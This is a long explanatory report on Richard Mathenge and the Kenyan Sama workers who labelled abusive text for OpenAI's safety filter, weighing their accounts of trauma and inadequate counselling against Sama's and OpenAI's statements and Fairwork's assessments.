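# Richard Mathenge on psychological harm and inadequate counselling for the Kenyan workers who labelled data for ChatGPT

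## Mathenge's job at Sama and the labelling work for OpenAI

Richard Mathenge is a Kenyan union organiser and former data labeller. In 2021 and 2022 he led a team in Nairobi that read abusive text and sorted it into categories for OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. His employer was Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Sama sells data labelling, in which staff attach categories to images or text so that an AI system can learn from them. Mathenge says reading the text traumatised his team and that the counselling was unfit for the purpose. Sama says licensed therapists were available at any time.

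TIME published the first detailed account of the project in January 2023. Its correspondent Billy Perrigo interviewed four of the workers and read hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including payslips. The four workers stayed anonymous because they feared losing their livelihoods. Mathenge and several colleagues spoke under their own names later that year.

### From customer service to team leader

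Mathenge grew up in Nairobi and took a degree in public relations. He worked in customer service for more than seven years, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Richard Mathenge*, and joined Sama in 2021. Alex Kantrowitz, who interviewed him for TheWrap, reports that Mathenge's first task was to label lidar images, the laser scans that self-driving cars make of the street around them. He marked people, vehicles and other objects in each scan to help the car's software learn to recognise them. When that project finished, Sama moved him to the OpenAI texts. He did not weigh the risks beforehand. The pandemic had hurt Kenya's economy, and he was glad to have a job at all.

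The Wall Street Journal's podcast episode *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023) features a second team leader, who had also supervised the labelling of roads, trees and traffic signs until the job changed in November 2021. Sama told its staff little about the new client, and some of them did not know at first that it was OpenAI.

As team leader, Mathenge oversaw a group of labellers and the analysts who checked their work. He told Hendrix, in *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* (2023), that he acted as a "bridge" between the company and the team, which meant monitoring how people were coping and passing their complaints to management. His job did not require him to read the passages all day, and when the directors pressed him to read some, he saw no need. He later changed his mind and read them because he wanted to know first-hand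 what the younger workers were dealing with.

### What the team did

From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text passages in regular deliveries. People had written some of the passages, and AI systems had generated others. TIME found that much of the text seemed to come from the worst parts of the internet. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's researchers reviewed the passages before sending them. Labellers in Nairobi then read each passage and assigned it a category and subcategory.

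Mathenge told TheWrap that the options on his team's list included child sexual abuse, erotic content, illegal content and non-sexual content. OpenAI's research paper on its text filter, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), uses almost the same scale. It divides sexual text into four grades: text involving minors, text about acts that would be illegal in real life, erotic text about legal acts, and harmless text such as sex education. The paper does not name Sama or any other contractor, so it is not a record of what happened in Nairobi, but its grades are close enough to Mathenge's list to make it a good guide to how OpenAI handled such labels in general.

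Sama split the workers into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Mathenge's group seems to have handled the sexual material, since Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst who worked under him, was on that team. Most of the workers were "agents", the junior grade, who read and labelled the text. Quality analysts checked their labels, and team leaders ranked above both. TIME reported around three dozen workers across the three teams, while The Wall Street Journal gives about 50 for the whole project. It is unclear whether the larger figure includes team leaders or people who joined later.

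The team worked nine-hour shifts, five days a week. Early passages were no more than two sentences long, but later ones were five or six paragraphs, and the longest was well over 1,000 words, according to TIME. Sama and the workers disagree about how many passages a labeller had to finish in a shift. Longer passages took more time and were harder to label. In March 2022, one labeller had a long explicit story in which a character who plainly did not consent at the start seemed to consent by the end. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to mark it as sexual violence. The document containing her question has no reply.

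TIME reported that workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on grade and performance. Mathenge told TheWrap that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour, sometimes less. Sama said the range was $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 an hour it charged OpenAI also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and the salaries of analysts and team leaders.

### Why the filter needed human readers

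GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, and it reproduced the violent and bigoted language they contained. The collection was too large to clean by hand, so OpenAI built a safety filter to detect abusive text and keep it from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI confirmed to TIME that Sama's Kenyan staff contributed to this filter, and that their work also helped remove abusive text from the data used to train later models.

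A filter of this kind is a small language model. The one that Markov and colleagues describe takes in a passage and estimates how likely it is to belong to each of eight categories of unwanted content. Developers train the model on many passages that people have already labelled, adjusting it until its scores match the labels. Passages near the border between categories are hard to label. A threatening sentence may be a real threat or a line from a novel, and a hateful remark may be the writer's own or a quotation that the writer goes on to condemn. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for such cases and held regular sessions to resolve disagreements between labellers and its own auditors.

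Cheaper substitutes for labelled customer text did not work well enough. Markov and colleagues trained one version of the filter on about 90,000 passages from public sources and tested it on text from OpenAI's real customers. They scored it from 0 to 1, with higher scores for catching abusive passages without flagging harmless ones. For self-harm, this version scored 0.063, which is close to useless. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the score to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled passages from real use as well raised it to 0.621. In a separate trial, adding a large amount of unchecked machine-written text made the filter worse.

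Abusive text is rare in ordinary use. Self-harm, for example, appeared in only 0.04% of the customer prompts that OpenAI sampled. Labellers reading passages at random would have spent nearly all their time on harmless ones, so OpenAI used an early version of the filter to select passages that looked abusive or that it was unsure about. About 40% of the passages selected this way contained something unwanted, against 3.4% of a random sample. This made labelling more efficient, but it would also mean that labellers read roughly twelve times as much abusive material in the same number of passages. The 40% and 3.4% figures come from an experiment by Markov and colleagues, and the mix sent to Nairobi may have been different, but every account from the workers suggests that it contained a high concentration of abuse.

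OpenAI's auditors rechecked samples in each category. When they found that more than 30% of a suspect group of labels were wrong, the whole group was labelled again, which could add to the amount workers had to read.

Mathenge usually describes the work as training the chatbot, and TheWrap calls it reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's own answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI's statements and the documents that TIME read suggest that the labels instead trained the filter between the model and the user. Mathenge also agreed, when Hendrix asked, that the job included feeding the chatbot hostile prompts to test its replies. He seems to have answered a leading question imprecisely, because the other accounts of the project mention only reading and sorting, and ChatGPT was not released to the public until eight months after the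 team had stopped. His description of the daily work otherwise matches those accounts.

AI models could now do some of the labelling that people in Nairobi did in 2021. By August 2023 OpenAI had published research in which GPT-4 moderated content about as well as a person, as Perrigo noted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). Researchers now test models that work from a written policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gives a model the labelling rules and a post, and asks it for the best matching label and a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

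### Labellers and moderators

The press usually calls Mathenge a content moderator, and he uses the title himself. Strictly, a content moderator reviews what users post on a platform such as Facebook and removes whatever breaks the rules. Sama also employed people in Nairobi to do that work. A moderator's decision affects a post by a real person, who may be in danger or pose a danger to others. A labeller's decision becomes one of tens of thousands of training examples and leaves published content unchanged, and the labeller may not know what the finished system is for.

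Mathenge's team also worked with different material from Facebook's moderators, reading text rather than watching videos and looking at photographs. Perrigo told Columbia Journalism Review that he took a while to understand how reading could traumatise anyone, until one of his sources explained that the effect built up over weeks and months of the same content. Most research on psychological harm in this work concerns moderators who view images, so some caution is needed in applying its findings to people who read text.

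Mathenge objects to the distinction between moderators and labellers. When both groups in Kenya voted to unionise in 2023, he complained that AI workers had too long been "treated as different and less than moderators", as Dupré reports in *About Time*. His point was about status and protection. The two jobs do involve different tasks, but both expose workers for hours a day to the worst things people write or film, and a counsellor is concerned with that exposure.

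### How the contract ended

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. The work was supposed to last a year but lasted five months, because Sama cancelled in February 2022 and delivered its last batch of labels in March. Sama attributes the cancellation to a separate pilot project, begun that February, to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. A billing document that TIME saw listed some of them under categories that are illegal to possess in the United States. Sama says that the agreement did not mention illegal content, that OpenAI added those instructions afterwards, and that its East African staff objected at once. Sama then stopped the pilot, gave notice on all its other OpenAI work, and dismissed the employees who had approved the request without proper vetting. OpenAI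 calls the affair a miscommunication and says it never wanted images of the most serious kind and did not open the files.

Four employees said their managers gave another explanation, that Sama was ending the OpenAI work because of an earlier TIME article by Perrigo. The article, published on 14 February, investigated Sama's treatment of its Facebook moderators, and at least one corporate client asked Sama to remove evidence of their relationship from its website. On 17 February Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues in a message that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". According to one worker, the human resources team said at a meeting in late February only that Sama did not want to expose its people to such content again.

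Sama has also said that moderation was never a core part of its business and that it made a strategic decision to leave the field. It announced that decision in January 2023, when it said it would give up all its moderation and text work, including a $3.9 million Facebook contract that employed about 200 people in Nairobi, to concentrate on labelling images for computer vision. The decision explains why Sama did not return to this kind of work, but the company's spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the reason for the 2022 cancellation was the dispute over the related project.

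The two remaining explanations, the images and the article, could both be true. OpenAI's statement confirms that something went wrong over the images, and Sama is unlikely to have fired staff just to support a cover story. But nobody has published the date when the East African staff raised their objection, so it is impossible to say whether Sama had decided to leave before the article appeared. The chief executive's message came three days after the damaging story, so it is hard to believe that the story played no part.

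The end of the OpenAI work was a mixed blessing for the workers. Most moved to other projects at Sama and lost a bonus of about $70 a month for handling explicit content. Others lost their jobs. Mathenge's contract ended while his former team was on another project, and he told Hendrix that managers had mistaken his complaints on the team's behalf for arrogance. He gives no date, but according to his biography on the page of his documentary, *Data Workers Organizing* (2024), he worked at Sama for two years, which would put his departure well after the OpenAI work stopped.

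On 1 May 2023 more than 150 workers from contractors for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Mathenge co-founded the union and, according to Sundance Collab's *Richard Mathenge*, is its administrator. In July he and three former colleagues petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate Sama and similar firms. That September TIME put him on its first list of the most influential people in AI, alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Musau's *Kenya's Richard Mathenge makes Time Magazine's list of 100 most influential people* (2023) quotes him telling the magazine that the people behind AI "are being treated as trash".

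## What Mathenge and his colleagues say about the harm and the counselling

Mathenge's account comes mainly from three interviews, with Alex Kantrowitz in May 2023, the Guardian that August and the Kenyan newspaper The Standard in May 2024. He talked mostly about his team in the first two and gave the fullest description of his own symptoms to The Standard. He also made a documentary with former colleagues in 2024.

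### What he noticed in his team and in himself

The first interview, Kantrowitz's *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him*, appeared on 19 May 2023 and also ran in TheWrap. Mathenge said his labellers grew withdrawn and lost interest in coming to work. "I can tell when my team is not doing well," he told TheWrap. He took this as a sign that they were not ready to deal with the texts they were labelling.

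As a team leader, Mathenge was well placed to see this kind of change, because people who withdraw slowly do not always notice it themselves. He worked with the same people for months, and monitoring how they coped was part of his job. But he gives no figures for absence or lateness, and workers earning about $1 an hour may have had other reasons for not wanting to come in.

Rowe (2023) adds in the Guardian article *It's destroyed me completely* that Mathenge's team ended its days on a group call, where people exchanged stories of the horrors they had read. The calls may have comforted them, but everyone also heard about passages that only one person had needed to read.

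Mathenge described his own state most fully to Wangari (2024), in The Standard's report *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*. He found it traumatic to come home and see children running around. He would remember what he had read and ask, "what if this content was about these children". Wangari also writes that Mathenge was projecting paranoid narratives onto children. Rowe had used almost the same words about Mophat Okinyi the year before, so the direct quotation is safer evidence of what Mathenge experienced.

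Unwanted thoughts set off by an ordinary sight resemble the intrusive memories of PTSD, but Mathenge does not mention a diagnosis to The Standard. TheWrap reports that he and his team repeatedly viewed explicit text, so such an effect is plausible.

His documentary features three former colleagues, Okinyi, Kings Korodi and a woman named Maureen. A researcher from the Data Workers' Inquiry, which publishes data workers' accounts of their jobs, travelled to Nairobi to help with the interviews. In the accompanying statement, Mathenge writes that the work damaged his colleagues' lives and that companies leave workers "used and dumped". His demands in the statement are mainly about pay, recruitment and training. He asks companies to put workers' well-being first, but makes no specific demand about counselling.

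### What his colleagues went through

Okinyi, the quality analyst on Mathenge's team, has given the most detailed account of anyone on the project. He told TheWrap that the reading gave him insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. He told Rowe that images still came into his mind when he was alone or about to sleep, and that after reading about rapists he began to avoid people and suspect those around him.

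He had recently married when the project began, and he doted on his wife's young daughter. According to The Wall Street Journal, he hid the nature of the job from his wife because he did not want to frighten her. Then he stopped wanting to be close to the girl, because seeing her reminded him of what he had read. One day in 2022 his wife, who was pregnant, asked him to bring home fish for dinner. He bought three pieces, one for each of them, but when he got home, she and her daughter had left with their belongings. When he asked why, she said he had changed and did not love her child.

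Okinyi's wife declined to comment to The Wall Street Journal, so the link between the job and the end of the marriage depends on his account of what she said. The marriage may have ended for other reasons, as the couple had married within months of meeting. His discomfort around his stepdaughter is harder to explain without the texts he read for the job.

Alex Kairu labelled violent passages on a different team. He had nightmares and became afraid of people. If he saw someone holding a fork or a razor blade, he pictured them cutting themselves. He asked his brother to stay with him before he slept, because he expected to start screaming. He had been outgoing before the project but became withdrawn during it, and his physical relationship with his wife suffered. Business Insider's *Content moderators who worked on ChatGPT say they were traumatized* (2023) identifies him as the man who told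 the Guardian that the work had "destroyed me completely".

Korodi told Wangari that passages about children disturbed him most. He began to dream about what he was reading, and when the dreams woke him he prayed. "You fall into depression without knowing," he said. He bought whatever antidepressants he could afford. He does not mention a doctor or a diagnosis, so his story is evidence of how bad he felt and how he coped, but only weak evidence of a particular illness.

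Text can have this effect because readers picture what it describes. Bill Mulinya, the other team leader, told The Wall Street Journal that nobody could read the passages without thinking about what was happening in them. One of the four anonymous workers in TIME's investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), had recurring visions of a scene from a single passage. He read similar material all week, and by Friday he was disturbed from thinking about it. All four workers said that the job had scarred them mentally.

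The symptoms often match what each person read. Kairu labelled violent passages and came to fear sharp objects. Okinyi and Mathenge worked with passages about sexual abuse and became uneasy around children. General unhappiness about pay or job security would not produce this pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that the texts themselves did harm. Kairu's difficulties with his wife don't obviously fit this pattern, but prolonged distress from any cause can affect a relationship.

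### What was wrong with the support

In interviews, the workers do not deny that Sama had counsellors. Mathenge told Kantrowitz that the counsellor he met was not qualified. "You could tell he was not professional," he said, citing questions he called basic, "What is your name?" and "How do you find your work?"

This shows less about the counsellor's qualifications than Mathenge supposes. He does not say he asked about the man's training, and a licensed therapist might well open a first meeting with the same questions. Whether the conversation ever went further matters more than how it began.

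Okinyi told The Wall Street Journal that after a full day of reading about abuse, he would go to a session of 30 minutes or an hour in which the counsellor asked about his day or his plans for the future. He told Rowe that the counsellors did not understand the particular toll of the work, and that the sessions "were never productive". His criticism holds even if every counsellor was licensed, as Sama says, because a therapist can be licensed and still not know how to help someone who reads about child abuse for a living.

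The four workers TIME interviewed told Perrigo that the sessions were unhelpful and that they could rarely attend because Sama pressed them so hard to be productive. Two said that Sama offered them only group sessions. One said that managers repeatedly refused his or her requests to see a counsellor alone. Sama disputes this. If the workers are right, the lack of private sessions was a serious failing, because it is hard to imagine a man telling a group of workmates that he no longer wanted to be near his stepdaughter.

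Mathenge's second complaint is about Sama's management. He told Rowe that he had tried to let the wellness department know what was happening to his team, "but they were very non-committal". This is more damaging than his remarks about the counsellor, who could simply have been a bad hire. If Mathenge is right, a supervisor told the department responsible for the workers' welfare that his team was struggling, and it made no clear promise to help. Passing on such warnings was his job, so he would have known whether he gave one and how the department replied. Sama's spokesperson says in TIME's *Mophat Okinyi* (2024) that nobody raised claims of mental health problems while the workers were employed. Mathenge has not said when he contacted the department, whom he spoke to or whether he did so in writing.

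He also told Rowe that when the OpenAI contract ended, the workers felt they had lost their income while they were still coping with "serious trauma". But not all of them lost their income. Sama moved most of the workers to other projects, and The Wall Street Journal reports that Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya stayed at the company until late 2022.

They did lose money. According to Perrigo, a junior labeller's basic pay was $170 a month, so losing the bonus for explicit content cut usual pay, before commission, by more than a quarter. For those who lost their jobs altogether, Mathenge's description may be accurate.

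Kairu makes a better case about the aftermath. Sama immediately moved him to labelling images of cars, but his mental health was getting worse. He told Rowe he wished someone had come back to him and asked, "What are you dealing with? What are you going through?" His complaint does not depend on anyone having lost a job. Taking a person off disturbing material does not end the nightmares, and Kairu says nobody checked whether his had stopped.

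### The petition to Parliament

In July 2023 the workers took their complaints to Kenya's National Assembly. Musau (2023), in *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*, names the four signatories as Mathenge, Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya, acting for the wider team. They wrote that Sama had hired them on temporary contracts that did not properly describe the job and that they had developed "severe mental illnesses". They listed PTSD, paranoia, depression, anxiety, insomnia and sexual dysfunction. They did not say who had which condition or whether a clinician had diagnosed any of the conditions.

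They asked the Assembly's Public Petitions Committee to investigate Sama and similar companies and examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected young workers. According to Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content*, they also wanted firms that exploit young Kenyans to lose their licences, and they wanted the Employment Act to cover outsourced staff.

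Their most important request about counselling was that occupational health law classify exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard. Reading about abuse would then be in the same class as dust or dangerous chemicals, which employers have to control. Companies could no longer treat counselling as an optional benefit. Musa Nyandusi, the labour ministry's secretary for occupational safety and health, told Wangari in 2024 that employers must provide a safe workplace and that the government had recognised loopholes in its policy.

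The petition overstates the lack of counselling in a sentence quoted in ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*: "Throughout the contract of training ChatGPT, we were not afforded psychosocial support." Two of the signatories, Mathenge and Okinyi, gave accounts that contradict this. Mathenge had already described meeting a counsellor, and the notes to Big Technology Podcast's *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Was Traumatizing*, Kantrowitz's audio interview with him, mention "insufficient counseling". Okinyi's account of his own sessions came out in the same week as the petition.

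The signatories may have meant that nothing they received deserved to be called support. Rowe's summary, that Sama offered the workers no support or inadequate support, covers both versions. Read literally, though, the petition's sentence is false, and Sama can easily rebut it by showing that it employed counsellors. The interviews are better evidence than the petition here because they are more detailed and because the workers concede a point in them that helps their former employer.

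Parliament does not appear to have acted on the petition. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) lists 114 petitions that reached the House between November 2022 and 11 June 2026. None concerns ChatGPT, OpenAI or Sama.

The tracker gives no reason for the absence. The Assembly's petitions for 2023 are numbered up to 82, but 29 of those numbers are missing from the list. The list still includes petitions that MPs later withdrew. Most likely, nobody presented the workers' petition to the House, so the committee never had to report on it. Cori Crider, director of Foxglove, a British legal non-profit that supported the workers, had told Rowe that she did not expect a response soon.

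Parliament has acted on other petitions about technology. In August 2023, a month after the workers filed theirs, the Speaker presented one calling for a ban on TikTok. The committee reported on it in September 2024, and the House adopted the report in February 2026. The House also adopted a report on legal protection for motorcycle riders who find work through apps.

Adar (2024), in *ICT committee wants digital reforms, in talks over BPO market opportunity*, reports that the chair of the Assembly's technology committee visited Sama's centre in April 2024, as the committee promised legal reforms to win Kenya more outsourcing work. Later, 35 tech workers asked a court to stop the Assembly from considering a bill that they say favours technology companies. They allege that the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, according to Business & Human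 Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

Almost everything known about the harm to this team comes from the workers' own words. Nobody has published a clinical assessment of them from the time of the project or afterwards. An assessment could have distinguished PTSD from milder distress and identified problems that people already had when they joined. Relying on memory is also a difficulty, because Mathenge gave his first interview to Kantrowitz 14 months after the labelling stopped and spoke to Wangari a year later.

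The named witnesses, Mathenge and Okinyi, were also asking for new laws. Mathenge had helped to found a union by the time of all three interviews, and Okinyi became its chairperson. Campaigners have reason to choose the worst examples and leave out colleagues who were fine. That does not make the examples untrue, and neither man talks as if he only wanted to damage the companies. Mathenge told Kantrowitz that he and his colleagues were "very proud" of having made ChatGPT safer, and Okinyi compares himself to a soldier who took bullets for other people.

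The best evidence against the suspicion that the campaign produced the complaints comes from four workers who spoke anonymously to TIME. They called the counselling unhelpful in accounts that Perrigo published in January 2023, more than three months before the union vote and six months before the petition. Because they were anonymous, they could gain no public standing from speaking.

TIME did not identify these four workers, and some of them may be among the named workers who spoke publicly later. Counting Mathenge, Okinyi, Kairu, Mulinya and Korodi, between five and nine people from the project have spoken of its toll. That is between a tenth and a quarter of the workforce, depending on which headcount is right. Several people describe serious harm, but their testimony cannot show how common it was, because labellers who coped well had little reason to contact a journalist.

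Mathenge and his colleagues discussed the texts at the end of the day and later organised together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had never talked to one another. A shared phrase like "inadequate counselling" could easily have spread through the group. They are less likely to have picked up the details from each other. Mathenge and Okinyi remember the counsellors asking different questions, and Kairu complains that nobody followed up after he changed jobs. Together they make a believable case that the counselling failed the people who have spoken about it.

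Documents could confirm or contradict much of this. Sama should have attendance records for its wellness sessions, and any messages Mathenge wrote to the wellness department would show what he reported and when. Neither he nor Sama has published any such documents.

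## What Sama and OpenAI say they provided, and where the accounts conflict

Sama and OpenAI gave their side mainly in short statements to journalists between January and August 2023. These statements describe the support labellers were entitled to. The workers mostly describe what happened when they tried to use it, so both sides can be right on some points.

### Sama's account

In January 2023 a Sama spokesperson told Perrigo it was "incorrect" that employees could attend only group sessions. The spokesperson said they could also have individual sessions with "professionally-trained and licensed mental health therapists" who were available at any time. In July the company told The Wall Street Journal that it had given workers access to prayer and meditation rooms, and that its leadership had been unaware of the project's psychological effect on workers. In August it told Business Insider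 that its medical benefits include reimbursement for specialists such as psychiatrists.

On paper, this is a reasonable package. A labeller having a bad week could talk to a counsellor at work, and one with PTSD could see a psychiatrist and claim back the cost. The prayer and meditation rooms matter less because they are not treatment, though they may help someone get through the afternoon.

The psychiatric cover could have been the most valuable of the benefits Sama described, because a psychiatrist can diagnose PTSD and prescribe medicine. Yet Korodi says he bought his own antidepressants. He may not have known about the benefit, or he may have bought them after leaving Sama. The cover may also have been small. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* puts medical cover for social media moderators, apparently at Sama, at about 50,000 shillings each (roughly $400), which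 the workers thought inadequate. Many of these moderators had signed non-disclosure agreements that stopped them from telling a therapist what was causing their symptoms. It is unclear whether the OpenAI labellers had the same cover or signed the same agreements. Sama described its benefits more than a year after the project ended, so they may have been different in 2021.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for managing the workers' pay and mental health provision, and that OpenAI set no productivity targets. It said it had understood that Sama offered wellness programmes and one-to-one counselling, that workers could opt out of any work without penalty, that exposure to explicit content was limited, and that specially trained staff handled sensitive material. OpenAI repeated this list in TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* and added that Sama's "commitment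 to good practices" was one reason it hired the company.

OpenAI calls this its "previous understanding", so it does not claim that the safeguards existed. Perrigo reports the hourly rate in the contracts but does not say whether they required any of these safeguards. The contracts and related emails would show whether OpenAI had a written promise from Sama or only an impression from sales meetings.

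The list fits poorly with what is known about the project. Anyone who opted out would presumably have lost the monthly bonus for explicit content, which a labeller with rent to pay would probably call a penalty, even if Sama might not. Neither company has said what the exposure limit was, and the workers describe reading this material for whole shifts. Mozilla's *The Humans in the Machine*, a podcast episode featuring Mathenge, reports that his team had a week of training before the text became explicit. That is little preparation for months of reading about child abuse, though it may be long enough to learn the categories.

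OpenAI asked Sama for more information about its working conditions, and Sama replied that it was leaving content moderation, according to TheWrap. TheWrap does not date the exchange. Sama announced its departure in January 2023, so OpenAI may have asked only after journalists had, and about ten months after receiving the last labels.

In July 2023 OpenAI told ITWeb Africa that annotation should be done "humanely and willingly" and that it sets and shares its "own ethical and wellness standards" for annotators. It did not respond to the petition's specific claims about Sama. Its statements are consistent with holding Sama responsible for meeting those standards, but a client that sets standards should also check that its contractor follows them. In its statements, OpenAI did not mention any check during the five months of labelling, or say whether the standards already existed in November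 2021 or whether Sama received them.

Adio Dinika of the Distributed AI Research Institute argues, in comments carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that hiring through intermediaries lets technology companies limit their responsibility because the intermediary gets the blame for psychological harm. Mathenge wants OpenAI to stop using middlemen. He told Mozilla that OpenAI would then learn directly what the workers were going through. If OpenAI employed the workers itself, it could no longer say that it had understood someone else to be providing counselling, though direct employment would not guarantee that the counselling was better.

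### Whether labellers could see a counsellor alone

Sama's statement that employees were entitled to individual sessions can be true even if the workers who spoke to Perrigo are right, because a supervisor can stop workers from attending sessions they are entitled to. The two who said they were offered only group sessions may not have known that individual ones were available. The repeated refusals that one worker described are harder to explain as a misunderstanding, and Sama did not address them in its statement.

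Some individual sessions probably took place, because the questions Okinyi and Mathenge remember counsellors asking sound more like ones from a private meeting than a group discussion. But both men ranked above the labellers who read the most text, and senior staff may have found it easier to get an appointment.

Sama could clear this up with a list of requests and appointments showing each person's grade, whether the session was individual, and who turned down any request. Workers may struggle to get such records. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes a worker who asked an outsourcing company for his data. After a month he received very little, and he could not access some of it.

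### Whether the counsellors were qualified for this work

If Mathenge means that the counsellor he met had no licence, his account contradicts Sama's, and the counsellors' names and licence numbers would show which is correct. But even licensed counsellors could have understood the work as poorly as Okinyi says they did.

It would be more useful to know whether the counsellors had experience with trauma and whether Sama told them what the labellers were reading. A counsellor who thought the labellers worked on pictures of cars would have had little reason to ask about nightmares. Session notes are rightly confidential, but Sama could publish the job description, the counsellors' qualifications and the instructions it gave them without revealing anything about a patient.

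### Whether the targets left time for counselling

Three workers told Perrigo they were expected to read and label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. They were among those who said pressure to be productive kept them from counselling. Sama said it asked for 70 passages a shift. Okinyi told the Guardian he read up to 700 a day, a figure Business Insider repeated.

The table divides the 540 minutes in a nine-hour shift by each figure, ignoring breaks, and shows how many passages a labeller would miss during an hour with a counsellor.

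| Passages per shift | Who gives the figure | Time for each passage | Passages missed in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Sama | 7.7 minutes | 8 |
| 150 | Three workers, lower end | 3.6 minutes | 17 |
| 250 | Three workers, upper end | 2.2 minutes | 28 |
| 700 | Okinyi, upper end | 46 seconds | 78 |

An hour of counselling takes up a ninth of the shift whatever the target, but the target determines how much spare time a labeller has to make it up. At a fairly normal reading speed of 240 words a minute, one of the longer passages, at 1,000 words, takes about four minutes to read. At Sama's rate, a labeller could read one, choose a category and still have more than three minutes left, so an hour's counselling would be easy to make up. At 250 passages a shift, the labeller would run out of time whenever the average passage was longer than about 520 words, even if choosing a category took no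 time. A labeller who took an hour for counselling would then fall behind or have to stay late.

The figures may describe different stages of the project, because the passages grew longer over time. A person could perhaps read 700 of the short early ones in a day, especially Okinyi, who was checking other people's labels. For the longer, later ones, 70 would be a more sensible target. Labellers may also have read more than their target, because they earned commission partly for speed.

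OpenAI's payments allow a rough check of the two figures. OpenAI told Perrigo that the contracts were worth about $150,000 over the course of the partnership, which at $12.50 an hour pays for 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 shifts. In that time, labellers would have finished about 93,000 passages at Sama's figure of 70 a shift, or about 333,000 at the workers' figure of 250. OpenAI sent Sama "tens of thousands" of passages, which fits Sama's figure better. But several people may have labelled the same passage, and Sama may have billed for fewer hours than people worked. If three labellers read each passage, 250 a shift would imply about 111,000 different passages, which is not far from OpenAI's total. Sama's figure still fits better, but not by enough to show that the workers are wrong.

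Knowing the correct target would not settle whether it kept labellers from counselling. A high target need not have kept anyone away if Sama lowered it on days when a labeller saw a counsellor, but without that adjustment even a modest target would have discouraged people who were already behind. Daily target sheets and the times at which labellers submitted their work would show what the target was and whether Sama lowered it for counselling. OpenAI's records could also help, since the company should know how many labels came back in each delivery.

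### What management knew

Sama told The Wall Street Journal that its leadership was unaware of the psychological effect on workers. Mathenge told Mozilla that when the content became explicit, he told the wellness department and his supervisors that the team needed psychiatric help "as soon as possible without any delay". This goes further than his earlier statement to Rowe that he had tried to inform the wellness department.

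Both accounts could be true, since a warning to a counselling team and a few supervisors in Nairobi may never have reached executives in San Francisco. But Sama's later statement that no employee raised such problems at the time contradicts Mathenge, unless Sama was counting only formal complaints.

The podcast dates Mathenge's hiring to late 2022, months after the labelling had ended, so it is poor evidence of when he gave his warning. But the account of the request for psychiatric help is his own, and a team leader is unlikely to have misremembered making it. An email from him or a report by the wellness department would show whether he made the request and how far up the company it went.

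Even if Sama's leaders were unaware of the harm, they could still have known about the risk. The bonus shows that the company knew the work was unpleasant enough to need extra pay, and that alone was a reason to ask how workers were coping.

### Fairwork's assessments of Sama

The most detailed outside evidence about Sama comes from Fairwork, a research project coordinated from the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. Fairwork scores companies out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It awards a point only when it has enough evidence, so a missing point can mean bad practice or a lack of evidence.

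Sama asked for the first assessment in early 2023, but it did not pay for the research and could not veto the findings. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023) describes visits to two Sama centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu, Uganda, that April and May. The team conducted 46 interviews, including some with managers. It reached some workers through Sama and others without the company's knowledge, which made it harder for Sama to choose who was interviewed.

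The team initially found that Sama appeared to meet none of the standards. Workers gave detailed accounts of depression, burnout and physical exhaustion as they tried to meet deadlines and targets. They also worried about secondary traumatic stress, which can come from repeated exposure to other people's trauma. After seeing the findings in August, Sama made or promised 24 changes. Its final score was 5 out of 10, including both points for conditions, the category that covers mental health.

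Several of the changes concerned counselling. Sama arranged training for its wellness team in spotting risk factors, promised to track how common problems were, and created a clear procedure for referring workers to outside psychologists and psychiatrists. Sama may already have reimbursed psychiatric care, but that benefit is much less useful to a distressed worker if nobody is responsible for referring them. In 2022, after public criticism, Sama had also set up an "ethics guild" to review new projects before accepting them, and it has turned some down as a result.

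The interviews make Sama's claim about its leadership more believable. Top managers told Cant and colleagues that they had not known how common one-month contracts were at the company, even though a significant proportion of its workers were on contracts of one or three months. Executives who missed that could also have missed a struggling team. Workers described a "culture of fear" in which complaining could lose them their jobs, and one team leader called workers who questioned targets "poison". This reflects badly on Sama, but it would explain why bad news did not reach top managers.

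Sama scored lower in the second assessment. Fairwork (2025) gave it 3 out of 10, with one point each for pay, conditions and contracts. Sama took part but did not allow visits to its sites or a survey of all its staff, so the researchers recruited 32 workers through unions, other contacts and a public call. They could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its 24 earlier commitments. Fairwork had stopped giving credit for promises that had not yet changed anything in practice, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that conditions had become worse.

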